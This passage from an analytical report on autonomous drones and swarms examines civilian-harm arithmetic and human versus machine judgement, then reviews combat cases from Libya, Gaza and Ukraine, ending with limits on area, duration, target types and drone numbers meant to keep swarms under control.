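The working paper's best-known example of accuracy is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which US aircraft attacked hundreds of times over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons can spare civilians because an attack then needs fewer bombs and smaller warheads. But people had chosen the bridge as a target, so the example shows the value of hitting a chosen target, not of letting software choose one. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a precise weapon does not protect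 civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target.

They suggest more modest uses of AI that address this problem directly. Software could warn that a person has walked into the target area, that new vehicles have parked beside a building since planners estimated the likely harm, or that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one analysts had been following. It could also point out a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed. Australia's armed forces have field-tested the detection of protected symbols.

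Some drones in a swarm could watch the target while others watched the roads leading to it, so a civilian car would be less likely to arrive unseen. The swarm could also warn everyone involved in the decision at the same time. That might have helped in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, when US helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians and caused 23 casualties. CNA reports that analysts watching video from a Predator drone had told its crew that children were present, but the ground troops responsible for the decision never learned of this.

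False warnings would add to the supervisor's workload, and people might treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are there. Still, the argument for software that helps people is stronger than the argument for autonomous attack, because a false warning about civilians usually delays a strike, while a false report of a target may start one. Such software also works with a person approving each attack, so it is not a reason to remove that person.

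### Does a machine that can wait make fewer mistakes?

Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide. The United States argues that robots scouting ahead would keep soldiers farther from the enemy and allow "tactical patience". This could plausibly have helped in Kunar, where the soldiers believed an attack was imminent.

However, aircraft that put no pilot at risk have not always been safer for civilians. CNA describes a study of operations in Afghanistan in which drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by manned aircraft. The drones had good cameras and precise weapons, but also a complicated chain of command in which information did not always reach the people who needed it. Commanders' confidence in the technology also led them to accept weaker targeting procedures. The study shows that removing the danger to a pilot is not enough to make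 strikes safer for civilians, though it covers only one period and one kind of operation and does not show that removing the pilot caused the difference.

In Uruzgan, the Predator had followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. Its crew was in no danger, and the vehicles had moved to about 12 kilometres from the US troops. But the crew believed the vehicles threatened those troops, and described them in more aggressive terms than the video analysts had used. When drones support soldiers on the ground, the perceived danger to those soldiers can make targeting decisions more urgent even if the drones and any crew are safe.

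Small drones also can't watch a target for as long as a Predator can. If one has a 20-minute battery and takes eight minutes to reach the area, it has 12 minutes left to watch a vehicle. Watching for three and a half hours would take 18 such drones, one after another. A swarm could rotate them, but how long it watched would depend on whether its commander was willing to drain batteries, and perhaps lose drones, to be more certain of the target.

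### Deliberate attacks in Kherson

Attacks in the Ukrainian province of Kherson show that human operators can deliberately target civilians even when they are safe themselves and can see clearly whom they are striking. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report to the UN Human Rights Council by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, found that Russian drone pilots had systematically attacked civilians there since July 2024. The pilots worked from across the Dnipro river and watched their targets through the drones' cameras. They struck people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, as well as ambulances. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

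The Commission interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to exact locations. Most attacks happened in daylight. In the incidents it investigated, the targets were visibly civilian, and it identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. It concluded that the pilots knew whom they were attacking, and that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions, and the Commission could not corroborate Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks because Russia provided neither information nor access.

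By September 2025, later investigations had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river, according to the United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025). UN News (2025) reported in October that the affected area included parts of Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces, and that the Commission had also found the crime of forcible transfer. The Commission drew on 500 public videos and 226 interviews, according to Defense News' *Russian drone strikes in Ukraine are war crimes, UN commission says* (2025). Such attacks have continued. Prosecutors said explosives dropped from a Russian drone killed a 59-year-old man in the Kherson suburb of Komyshany on 26 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A Russian drone killed a local resident* (2026).

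These pilots flew each drone themselves and chose each victim. Human control makes it possible to attack only military targets, but does not guarantee it. Arkin worries that distance makes killing easier, because people far from their victims can avoid thinking of them as human.

Autonomous drones would not necessarily have protected the residents. According to one message on a Russian Telegram channel, any movement inside a "red zone" was a target. Software could follow that instruction without misidentifying anything, because detecting movement is easier than recognising a soldier. Arkin's rule-based check would block such an attack, but the army that controls the software could remove the check.

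Autonomy could make deliberate attacks easier to expand. An army would need fewer willing people to operate a swarm than to pilot each drone, so there would be fewer who might refuse or later testify. Investigators could also lose evidence. The Commission relied heavily on videos from the drones' own cameras, and a drone that transmits nothing leaves no such record unless someone recovers it. Arkin's hope that robots would report abuses therefore depends on who receives the reports.

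### Is lawful judgement more than classification?

Some critics would object to autonomous targeting even if armies used it in good faith. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that software lacks the common-sense understanding of a situation that soldiers use to tell whether someone is a threat. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war requires a person to weigh the reasons for killing someone, so a machine that usually reached the right answer would still not satisfy it. According to CNA, the ICRC also reserves the legal judgement for people, and thought in 2018 that a person would probably still need to trigger each attack or be able to call it off.

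Sharkey's objection is partly a prediction, which better software could prove wrong, but Asaro's doesn't depend on how accurate the software is. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that what matters to civilians is the danger they face. CNA cites the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma if autonomous weapons put non-combatants at less risk than human combatants do. Lewis argues that if armies could show this lower risk, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I might even require them to use such weapons as a feasible precaution.

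Lewis also doubts that people exercise the judgement critics credit them with. At the CCW talks in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis replies that US soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed threatening and later proved to be mentally ill or impaired.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a person will always notice, but his account of Uruzgan also shows what human judgement can add. After the first missiles, the helicopter pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothing run from the vehicles. They knew that Afghan women often wore such clothes, so they stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties. No one had told them to look for coloured clothing. Designers could later add that clue to a program, but they would have to anticipate other clues in advance.

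The disagreement matters more for fighters in a village than for an isolated radar. A commander can assess the radar before launch, but in the village the software would have to classify behavior that its designers may not have foreseen.

### Fewer mistakes per strike can mean more deaths

A better error rate protects civilians only if the number of attacks does not grow too much. The expected harm has three parts:

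civilian casualties = strikes × share of strikes that harm civilians × casualties per harmful strike

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 4% of them harm civilians. It then acquires a swarm that halves this rate but lets the army strike three times as often.

| | Strikes | Share that harm civilians | Harmful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Half the rate, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
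| Half the rate, three times as many strikes | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

If machine targeting halved the share of strikes that harm civilians but tripled the number of strikes, total harm would rise by 50%, assuming the same number of casualties per harmful strike. If the share started at 4%, it would have to drop below 1.33% for total harm to fall. A smaller warhead would reduce the casualties per harmful strike, but a rule that sends nine drones at one misidentified van could increase them.

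A low casualty rate per strike can be weak evidence that civilians are being spared. In August 2024, the governor of Kherson province counted about 3,300 Russian drone attacks in 30 days, along with seven deaths and 112 injuries. Even if drones caused all of those casualties, there were fewer than four per 100 attacks. Yet the Commission later judged the campaign that included these attacks to be a crime against humanity.

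The defenders reply that new strikes may replace more harmful ones. Suppose the 2,000 additional drone strikes replace 2,000 artillery attacks, 5% of which would have harmed civilians. Without the swarm, the army would have carried out 140 harmful attacks, 40 from its original strikes and 100 from artillery. With the swarm, it would carry out 60 harmful attacks. More accurate weapons can also reduce the number of attacks needed, as they did at the Thanh Hoa bridge.

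Machine targeting could harm fewer civilians or more, depending largely on what an army would have done without the swarm. Cheap drones and fewer staff make it easier to attack targets that previously weren't worth a missile or a pilot's time, which is a reason to expect at least some additional attacks. Ukraine's report that successful AI-guided strikes grew tenfold in 2026 shows how fast use can expand, but not how many of those strikes replaced attacks that would have happened anyway.

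### Will armies pay for discrimination?

Targeting systems that can spare civilians will not help if armies buy cheaper weapons without them. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that a weapon needs less computing power and cheaper sensors if its user does not care whom it hits. He thinks most countries currently have little motive to build such indiscriminate weapons, because telling targets apart is useful in battle. But he warns that falling costs could tempt some states to acquire them as a deterrent, or to supply them to armed groups that act on their behalf.

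An example shows when an army would find it militarily useful to pay for drones that distinguish military from civilian vehicles. Suppose the same money buys either 1,500 drones that attack any vehicle they find or 1,000 with the detector from the earlier examples, which flags 95% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. Suppose also that every drone eventually hits a vehicle.

| Place | Drones | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
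|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, 95% of vehicles military | 1,500 without a detector | 1,425 | 75 |
| Front line, 95% of vehicles military | 1,000 with a detector | About 999 | About 1 |
| Town, 1% of vehicles military | 1,500 without a detector | 15 | 1,485 |
| Town, 1% of vehicles military | 1,000 with a detector | About 490 | About 510 |

In the town, even a buyer who cared nothing for civilians would want the detector, because drones without it would waste nearly all their warheads. Near the front, where most vehicles are military, the same buyer would prefer drones without it. Self-interest therefore gives the few civilians still there the least protection. The law forbids attacks by drones without a detector in both places, but near the front, obeying it goes against the buyer's interests.

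Armies also want to avoid hitting their own troops, but the methods they use need not protect civilians. CNA notes that friendly fire was easier to reduce than civilian casualties, partly because friendly forces can share information about who and where they are. Similarly, an army could fit its vehicles with electronic tags that its drones recognise. The drones would then avoid hitting those vehicles without being any better at recognising an ambulance.

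Past purchases give some support to Choussat's concern. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see armed forces seeking equipment to reduce civilian harm. Armed forces had bought precision-guided weapons to hit military targets more effectively, and any protection for civilians was a by-product. The United States sees this as a reason for optimism, because accuracy serves both military and humanitarian aims. The example suggests that the two aims coincide in many cases but not all.

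### What a fair comparison would measure

No public data show whether autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than people do in comparable attacks. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026, but these figures cover all weapons. To calculate casualty rates for each kind of targeting, researchers would also need to know how many strikes there were and whether a person or a machine chose each target.

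Armed forces can collect such data. In Afghanistan, ISAF recorded civilian harm, and CNA analysts calculated the share of strikes that caused it. When the analysts noticed in January 2011 that the rates for several types of operation were rising, ISAF changed its practices and the rates fell. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the rate also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy puts civilians in danger. A swarm that attacks ships would probably harm civilians less often than infantry in a city, even if its software were poor.

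A fair comparison would match attacks on similar targets in similar places under three arrangements: people using the best current procedures, the same people with software that warns them about civilians, and a swarm that selects targets by itself. If people with the warning software protected civilians as well as the swarm did, there would be no humanitarian reason to remove people from the decision. Analysts would also have to count total casualties and the military results achieved, because a low casualty rate per strike could still mean many casualties if the number of strikes rose sharply.

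Comparisons of machine and human targeting should measure harm to civilians, not only whether the weapon follows its rules. CNA draws this lesson from an early study of self-driving cars, published in 2015. The cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones because they did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes, although none of the crashes was their fault. A swarm could likewise follow its rules and still kill people who behaved in ways its designers had not expected.

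Researchers could start by giving human analysts and software the same recorded video, including footage of past mistakes, and comparing their decisions. This would require no new attacks, but it would measure only how well each identifies targets, not whether a commander would wait longer or attack more often with a swarm.

Field results would take much longer to collect. If 4% of human-directed strikes harm civilians and 2% of swarm strikes do, analysts would need about 1,140 independent strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Drones in a swarm can share errors, so each mission might count as only one observation, and the army could need about 1,140 swarm missions with the same software.

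## What have autonomous drones and swarms done in combat?

The public combat record contains far fewer than 1,140 comparable missions. It consists mainly of five cases, and most of the evidence comes from one side of a war or from companies that make drones or their software.

| Case | Drones | Did they coordinate? | Who chose the target? | Reported result | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
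| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Not reported | Unclear | Attacks on convoys and retreating troops, alongside other weapons | UN investigators |
| Gaza, 2021 | Apparently few | Reportedly yes | Unclear | Dozens of targets hit, together with other weapons | Israeli officials, through local media |
| Swarmer missions, Ukraine | Usually three, up to eight | Yes | Apparently a person | Attacks on soldiers, equipment and infrastructure | An unnamed officer and the software company |
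| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Ten | Not reported | Software, in an area people chose | Two soldiers killed and a truck hit | A drone maker |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About six | Not reported | People chose a petrol station or its surroundings, and software chose what to hit there | Three civilians killed | Ukrainian officials and investigators |

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord began an offensive against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supplied the government with armed drones, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The Kargu-2 dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

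A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported to the Security Council that combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, without specifying which. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself to a target its user has picked, but the word "find" suggests the panel meant a weapon that looks for its own target.

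The panel did not report that a robot had autonomously killed a person, though several news outlets took this passage as the first evidence that one had. The panel's account of the offensive does not give the number of Kargu-2s used or the date or place of any attack by one, and it mentions no victims of such an attack. Because of the "or", it is unclear whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted drone hit any given convoy. Government forces were also firing howitzers and rockets.

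The phrase "significant casualties" in the panel's report has caused particular confusion. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints an analysis by James Vincent from The Verge. Vincent correctly pointed out that the panel never said outright that unsupervised machines had killed people, but he took "significant casualties" to mean losses among Haftar's forces in general. The panel used the phrase for losses of Pantsir anti-aircraft systems, which occurred even when the systems used optical sensors to avoid jamming. The systems' crews may well have died too, but the panel was not referring to them.

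Specialists interviewed by The Verge disagreed about how the Kargu-2 was used. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to select targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But STM had advertised machine-learning algorithms for use against vehicles and people.

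The panel's list of embargo violations is firmer evidence that the weapon was in Libya. According to the list, the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible. It also includes a Harpy, the radar-seeking weapon described earlier, with a date of 6 April. If government forces used the Harpy, the Kargu-2 was not the only autonomous weapon in the campaign, and perhaps not the first.

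In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that the debate about a "first killing" misses the important legal questions. A commander could largely avoid having to tell civilians from fighters by using the drone only where no civilians are expected. But retreating troops may include people who are wounded or trying to surrender. Software might detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, but it could easily miss an internal injury or a soldier too badly hurt to let go of a weapon. Nasu adds that using the drone while knowing it cannot spare these people may amount to an unlawful order to give no quarter. The panel did not say whether anyone used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

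### Israel's swarm in Gaza

During its war with Hamas in May 2021, Israel used groups of small quadcopters to look for rocket launchers in Gaza, with each group watching its own area. The military's experimental Ghost Unit deployed them dozens of times in 11 days, according to *IDF reveals Ghost Unit drone swarms pinpoint rocket launchers in Gaza*, the advocacy website United With Israel's summary of a report by the Israeli outlet Walla News. AI also helped analysts search satellite and aerial pictures for launch sites.

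An article from the Modern War Institute calls Israel's use of drones over Gaza the first use of a true swarm in combat, because the drones communicated and made decisions together, though it acknowledges that little is known about the event. Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) more modestly describes a small number of drones, made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems, that coordinated their searches. Nothing reported at the time suggested an especially sophisticated system. Coordinated searching would be enough to make the group a swarm, but The Straits Times notes that it is unclear how the drones communicated.

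It is also unclear how much of the attacking the drones did. The Modern War Institute article says that Israel used the swarm along with other missiles and munitions to strike "dozens" of targets, and Defense One mentions mortars and ground-based missiles. Walla's "dozens" counts deployments, not targets, so the two figures do not confirm each other. If a drone found a launcher and a mortar crew then fired at it, a person had a chance to check the target, but no public evidence shows how carefully anyone did so.

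The swarm operated near civilians. Defense Update describes rocket launchers dug in among populated neighbourhoods and industrial facilities, and says Israeli land forces used unmanned systems to find and strike hidden targets without crossing the border. Even a correctly identified launcher could have residents beside it. The published accounts give no figures for civilians harmed in attacks the swarm supported.

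Israel has apparently said little about swarms since. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says some drone experts suspect technical difficulties because of this silence. The Israeli military declined to comment, and secrecy would explain the silence equally well.

### Ukraine's Swarmer missions

The best-documented combat swarms are small groups of Ukrainian drones that use software from the company Swarmer. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines, about a year before the Journal's report, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. An unnamed senior Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units had used as many as eight.

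The Cipher Brief later attributed the hundred uses to battlefield units in general. In the original report, one officer gave that figure for his own unit, so the total for Ukraine was probably higher. The company was also preparing to fly more than 100 drones, but in a test rather than in combat.

In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the other two. The drones then decide among themselves which one releases its bombs first, and when. They also adapt if, for example, one runs low on battery. This makes them a swarm, though a very small one. Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, said the missions fall short of what many people would call a full swarm, but that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

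The accounts differ slightly on who chooses the target. According to the officer, an operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and the command to engage once it has been spotted. This could mean that a person sees the trench and then orders the attack, or that the operator gives the order in advance and the software decides what counts as an enemy position. The second would make the group an autonomous weapon. The Straits Times supports the first reading, reporting that the operator uses the scout to find a target and the bombers then engage it automatically. Swarmer also says that a person ultimately decides whether to fire. On the available evidence, the software chooses the timing and order of attack but not the target.

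A planner, a drone operator and a navigator run a mission that would otherwise need nine people. With three drones, that is still one person per drone, a much smaller saving in staff than the largest experiments on supervision might suggest. The officer also recalled that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, a problem that Phillips and colleagues expected in larger swarms.

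None of this measures how well the swarms distinguish civilians from soldiers. A trench that a person has identified is an easy case, and the officer gave no count of mistaken attacks. Even if a hundred missions had harmed no civilians, the true share of missions that harm civilians could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three (a 95% upper bound). That bound would apply only to missions of the same kind.

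Other Ukrainian systems, such as Pasika, also leave the choice of target to a person. The Straits Times reports that an operator in the National Guard's 11th Brigade found Pasika highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. Coordination could plausibly provide this advantage without software deciding whom to attack.

### Large attacks that were not clearly swarms

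Some single operations have used much larger numbers of drones. In June 2025, Ukraine sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases in Operation Spider Web, but The Cipher Brief reports that the attack relied heavily on human direction. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow part of the front, reaching targets up to 20 kilometres deep. The Straits Times says only that swarms "may have played a role". The commentators were explaining a rapid Ukrainian advance, so they had a reason to emphasise the size of the attack.

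The word "swarm" adds to the confusion. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words in the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Like the drone light shows described earlier, these attacks show that many drones can fly at once but not that they can coordinate with each other.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes the country's newest group-control system, whose drones deliver cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them on one screen and takes manual control of each in the final minutes, which is far from one person directing a hundred attacks.

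The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. But the manual stage limits how many drones one operator can handle. If it takes three minutes per drone, for instance, the operator can bring in at most 20 an hour, however many are in the air. When the drones carry cargo, the resulting queue only delays supplies. Using the same arrangement for attacks would give a person time to look at each target, but it would sacrifice much of the speed that makes swarms attractive.

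### The test near Bakhmut

The clearest claim that autonomous drones sent to attack soldiers have killed people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. New Scientist published an interview with him on 10 June 2026 about a battlefield test two years earlier. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

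According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what the company called "Terminator Mode". The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) also gives the toll as two soldiers and describes the mission as a one-off test.

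If the account is accurate, the drones selected and attacked people without further human intervention. Nothing in the account shows that they worked as a swarm by exchanging information or dividing the targets among themselves. The ten drones reportedly killed two soldiers and hit a truck. The others may have missed, crashed, found nothing or hit the same targets, which is difficult to determine without video from the drones. The later inspection also could not establish by itself that these drones, rather than other weapons on an active front, had killed the soldiers.

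The test provides almost no evidence about target recognition, because drones told to attack everything they see don't need to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Any protection for civilians came from the people who chose the area and judged that it contained none. That judgement may have been correct, but nobody could have cancelled the attack if a civilian had appeared. Nasu's concern about wounded and surrendering soldiers would apply in full even in an area without civilians.

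Kokhanovskyy would benefit if people saw the test as a dramatic success, because he thinks Ukraine should relax its restrictions on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that currently requires a person only at the last step. But he disclosed an operation that was likely to attract criticism of Ukraine, so he is less likely to have invented the whole episode. The claim that the test happened is therefore more credible than the claim that "everything" in the area would die.

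Tom's Hardware describes the Ukrainian restriction as a ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people, while Small Wars Journal describes it as a ban on all fully autonomous final targeting. Ukraine has since tested, in Russian-occupied Crimea, drones that choose their own targets. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that these tests were aimed at fuel storage sites and military equipment. Only the narrower ban would allow these tests. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the tests had killed no civilians.

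### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia strike is the best-documented case of a drone killing civilians after reportedly choosing its own target. On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front. They carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. The Insider reports that one failed to get round a building near the station. It exploded close to people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

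Most of what is publicly known about the drone's software comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniya drones, the model used in the attack. They found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so specialists could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

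The drone's code is stronger evidence than its missing antennas that software chose the target. The code contained a list of object categories, which would serve little purpose if the drone only had to reach a fixed point. From that list, investigators concluded that the drone was most likely looking for propane tanks. The missing antennas do not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can follow stored terrain pictures to coordinates that a person has entered and hit them without a radio link.

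Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Times' reporters saw wreckage from two drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article, so the reading of the code still depends on Ukrainian specialists. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian autonomous weapons and the foreign chips inside them, though that does not make the specialists wrong.

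#### How precisely did people set the target?

Reports of the strike describe the operators' instructions in different ways:

- The Insider writes that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station.
- Meduza describes the same arrangement in general terms: an operator programs a drone to fly to a particular target, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks its final target as it approaches.
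- International Business Times writes that operators sent it to the general vicinity of the station.
- Hindustan Times writes in one place that they launched it towards a petrol station, and in another that they sent it to an area without designating a target.

All four outlets draw on the Times, so their accounts are not independent, and the differences may come from paraphrasing. Those differences still affect how to classify the attack. If the operators chose that station and the software only picked which part of it to hit, people made the main targeting decision, and the attack resembled terminal guidance. If they sent the drone to a neighbourhood and let it attack any propane tank there, the software chose the target. The distance over which the drone was allowed to search would help settle the question, but the reports do not give it.

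#### Three separate failures to consider

A human made the first decision, which was to send armed drones to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and none of the reports describes any military use of this one.

The software made the second decision, apparently by searching for propane tanks. There is no evidence that it mistook something else for a tank. It may have correctly identified what its developers had trained it to find, though that would not have made the attack lawful. Aiming at a tank could also cause more casualties, since burning fuel may reach people whom the drone's explosive would not.

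Finally, the drone hit a building because it failed to navigate around it. If a person had aimed it at the same station, it might have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working video link might have steered clear, or broken off on seeing people nearby, but pilots also crash and, as in Kherson, may attack civilians on purpose. Better navigation would have spared the three people who died at the building, while better target recognition would not, but the drone might then have hit the propane tanks and killed others.

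Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) makes a broader claim, that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's wording is safer because earlier deaths could have gone unrecognised. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Russia had used the V2U for longer.

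No report so far shows that the Zaporizhzhia drones coordinated. They flew in a group but kept radio silence, so they could not have coordinated by radio, and no account describes them watching one another as V2Us seem to do. The strike is evidence about autonomous weapons launched together, and the three deaths cannot be attributed to unpredictable swarm behaviour or to an error that spread from drone to drone.

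### How much the record can establish

Small groups of drones can coordinate in combat while a person chooses the target, as they did in the Swarmer missions. Drones can also apparently find and attack targets without a radio link, as in Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia. The V2U may both coordinate with other drones and select targets autonomously, but the evidence that it coordinates is indirect. The largest combat swarm with a reported size had eight drones, while the debate about control concerns swarms of hundreds or thousands.

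Autonomous targeting has probably been used more often than the known cases show. Kallenborn pointed out after the Libya report that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or software is choosing its targets. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine how targets were chosen because some drones failed to explode and the computer was unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, a similar attack could leave much weaker evidence.

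The sources also have different interests. STM had reason to deny an autonomous attack that might bring legal trouble, while Kokhanovskyy had reason to present one as a success. Swarmer needs customers and investors. Statements against a source's interest, such as the Ukrainian officer's admission that the drones had overloaded their network, deserve more weight. But even a truthful count of successful attacks would not show how many civilians the software had examined or wrongly selected as targets.

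No publicly known case shows how a large autonomous swarm performs among civilians. The closest setting was Gaza in 2021, where drones searched for launchers in a populated territory, but there were apparently few of them, and it is not known whether they chose what to attack. In Zaporizhzhia, civilians were present and software selected a target, but there was no sign of a swarm. The combat record therefore does not confirm the prediction that large swarms will spread mistakes through a town, or support a claim that armies have learned to prevent this.

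## Which limits on use would keep a swarm under control?

Armies can use a swarm in some places without trusting it everywhere. A commander can restrict where the drones search, for how long, what they may attack and in what numbers, and can keep a way of stopping them. Each limit reduces some danger to civilians, but it also makes the swarm less effective militarily and can itself fail.

### Area and duration

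A boundary on the map keeps drones away from people whose presence the commander never assessed, such as villagers living near the route of a flock that splits at a tall building. A time limit deals with civilians who arrive after launch, as the commander's information goes out of date. Both reduce the number of civilian objects that the software examines, and so the number it can get wrong:

expected wrongful selections = f × (d × A + r × T)

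Here f is the false-positive rate, d the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A the area in square kilometres, r the number of civilian vehicles that drive in per hour, and T the duration in hours. Suppose the software wrongly selects 1% of civilian vehicles, there are ten per square kilometre, and another 30 drive in each hour on a main road.

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrongful selections |
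|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 1 hour | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 km² | 1 hour | 40 | 0.40 |
| 2 km² | 10 minutes | 25 | 0.25 |
| 1 km² | 10 minutes | 15 | 0.15 |

In this example, shortening the search helps more than halving the area because most of the civilian vehicles arrive while the drones are searching. In a suburb with many parked cars and little traffic, a smaller area would help more.

Limits on search area and time let some targets escape. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses an area one kilometre wide in a minute, and an enemy who knows that the drones search for ten minutes can stay under cover until they stop.

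A drone can also keep to a boundary only as accurately as it estimates its own position. If that estimate can be wrong by 200 metres, a careful planner draws the boundary 200 metres further in on every side, which shrinks a square one kilometre across to 600 metres across, or 36% of its original area. A commander in a hurry may leave out this margin. A boundary does not protect a school that the planner's map still shows as part of a military compound, as the school in Minab was before the wall went up.

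Time limits are easier to enforce, because a clock is simple and the battery already limits flight time. It is harder to decide what an armed drone should do when its time runs out. If it lands in a street with a live warhead, it remains a danger to civilians after the attack ends.

### Target types and places without civilians

A commander can restrict the software's targets to military objectives by nature, such as radars and tanks. This avoids the problem of objects whose legal status changes while their appearance stays the same. If the target list includes no buses, the software will not deliberately select the borrowed bus in the ICRC's example, though it could still mistake the bus for a listed target.

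This limit would prevent the swarm from searching for many military targets, since armies also move in trucks and on foot. People could still choose those targets themselves. The limit fails if the list in the software is broader than the commander's order, for instance if "armoured vehicle" includes any truck with metal plates on its sides. It also does not protect people standing next to a real tank.

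Keeping swarms away from civilians altogether protects against a wider range of errors, including unforeseen ones. A swarm that mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles cannot hit an ambulance where there are none. But front lines often run through towns, and enemy forces could avoid swarm attacks by staying in them.

Commanders can also be wrong about who has left. If 98% of a town's 20,000 residents flee, 400 remain, and they do not lose their legal protection by ignoring a warning to leave. An army that believes the town is empty may lower its detection threshold, which puts those 400 people at greater risk than residents of a town known to be full.

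### The number of drones

Capping the number of drones in the air can keep a supervisor from being overwhelmed. A cap is less useful against shared mistakes, because even a few drones with the same software can all misidentify the same van.

A cap on attacks deals with shared mistakes more directly. Suppose 100 drones run software that labels ambulances with protective cages as armoured vehicles. Without a cap, they might attack every such ambulance they find. If they must stop after five attacks between them until a person has looked at pictures of what they hit, they can destroy at most five. That would still be a terrible loss, but the person could then ground every drone with that software.

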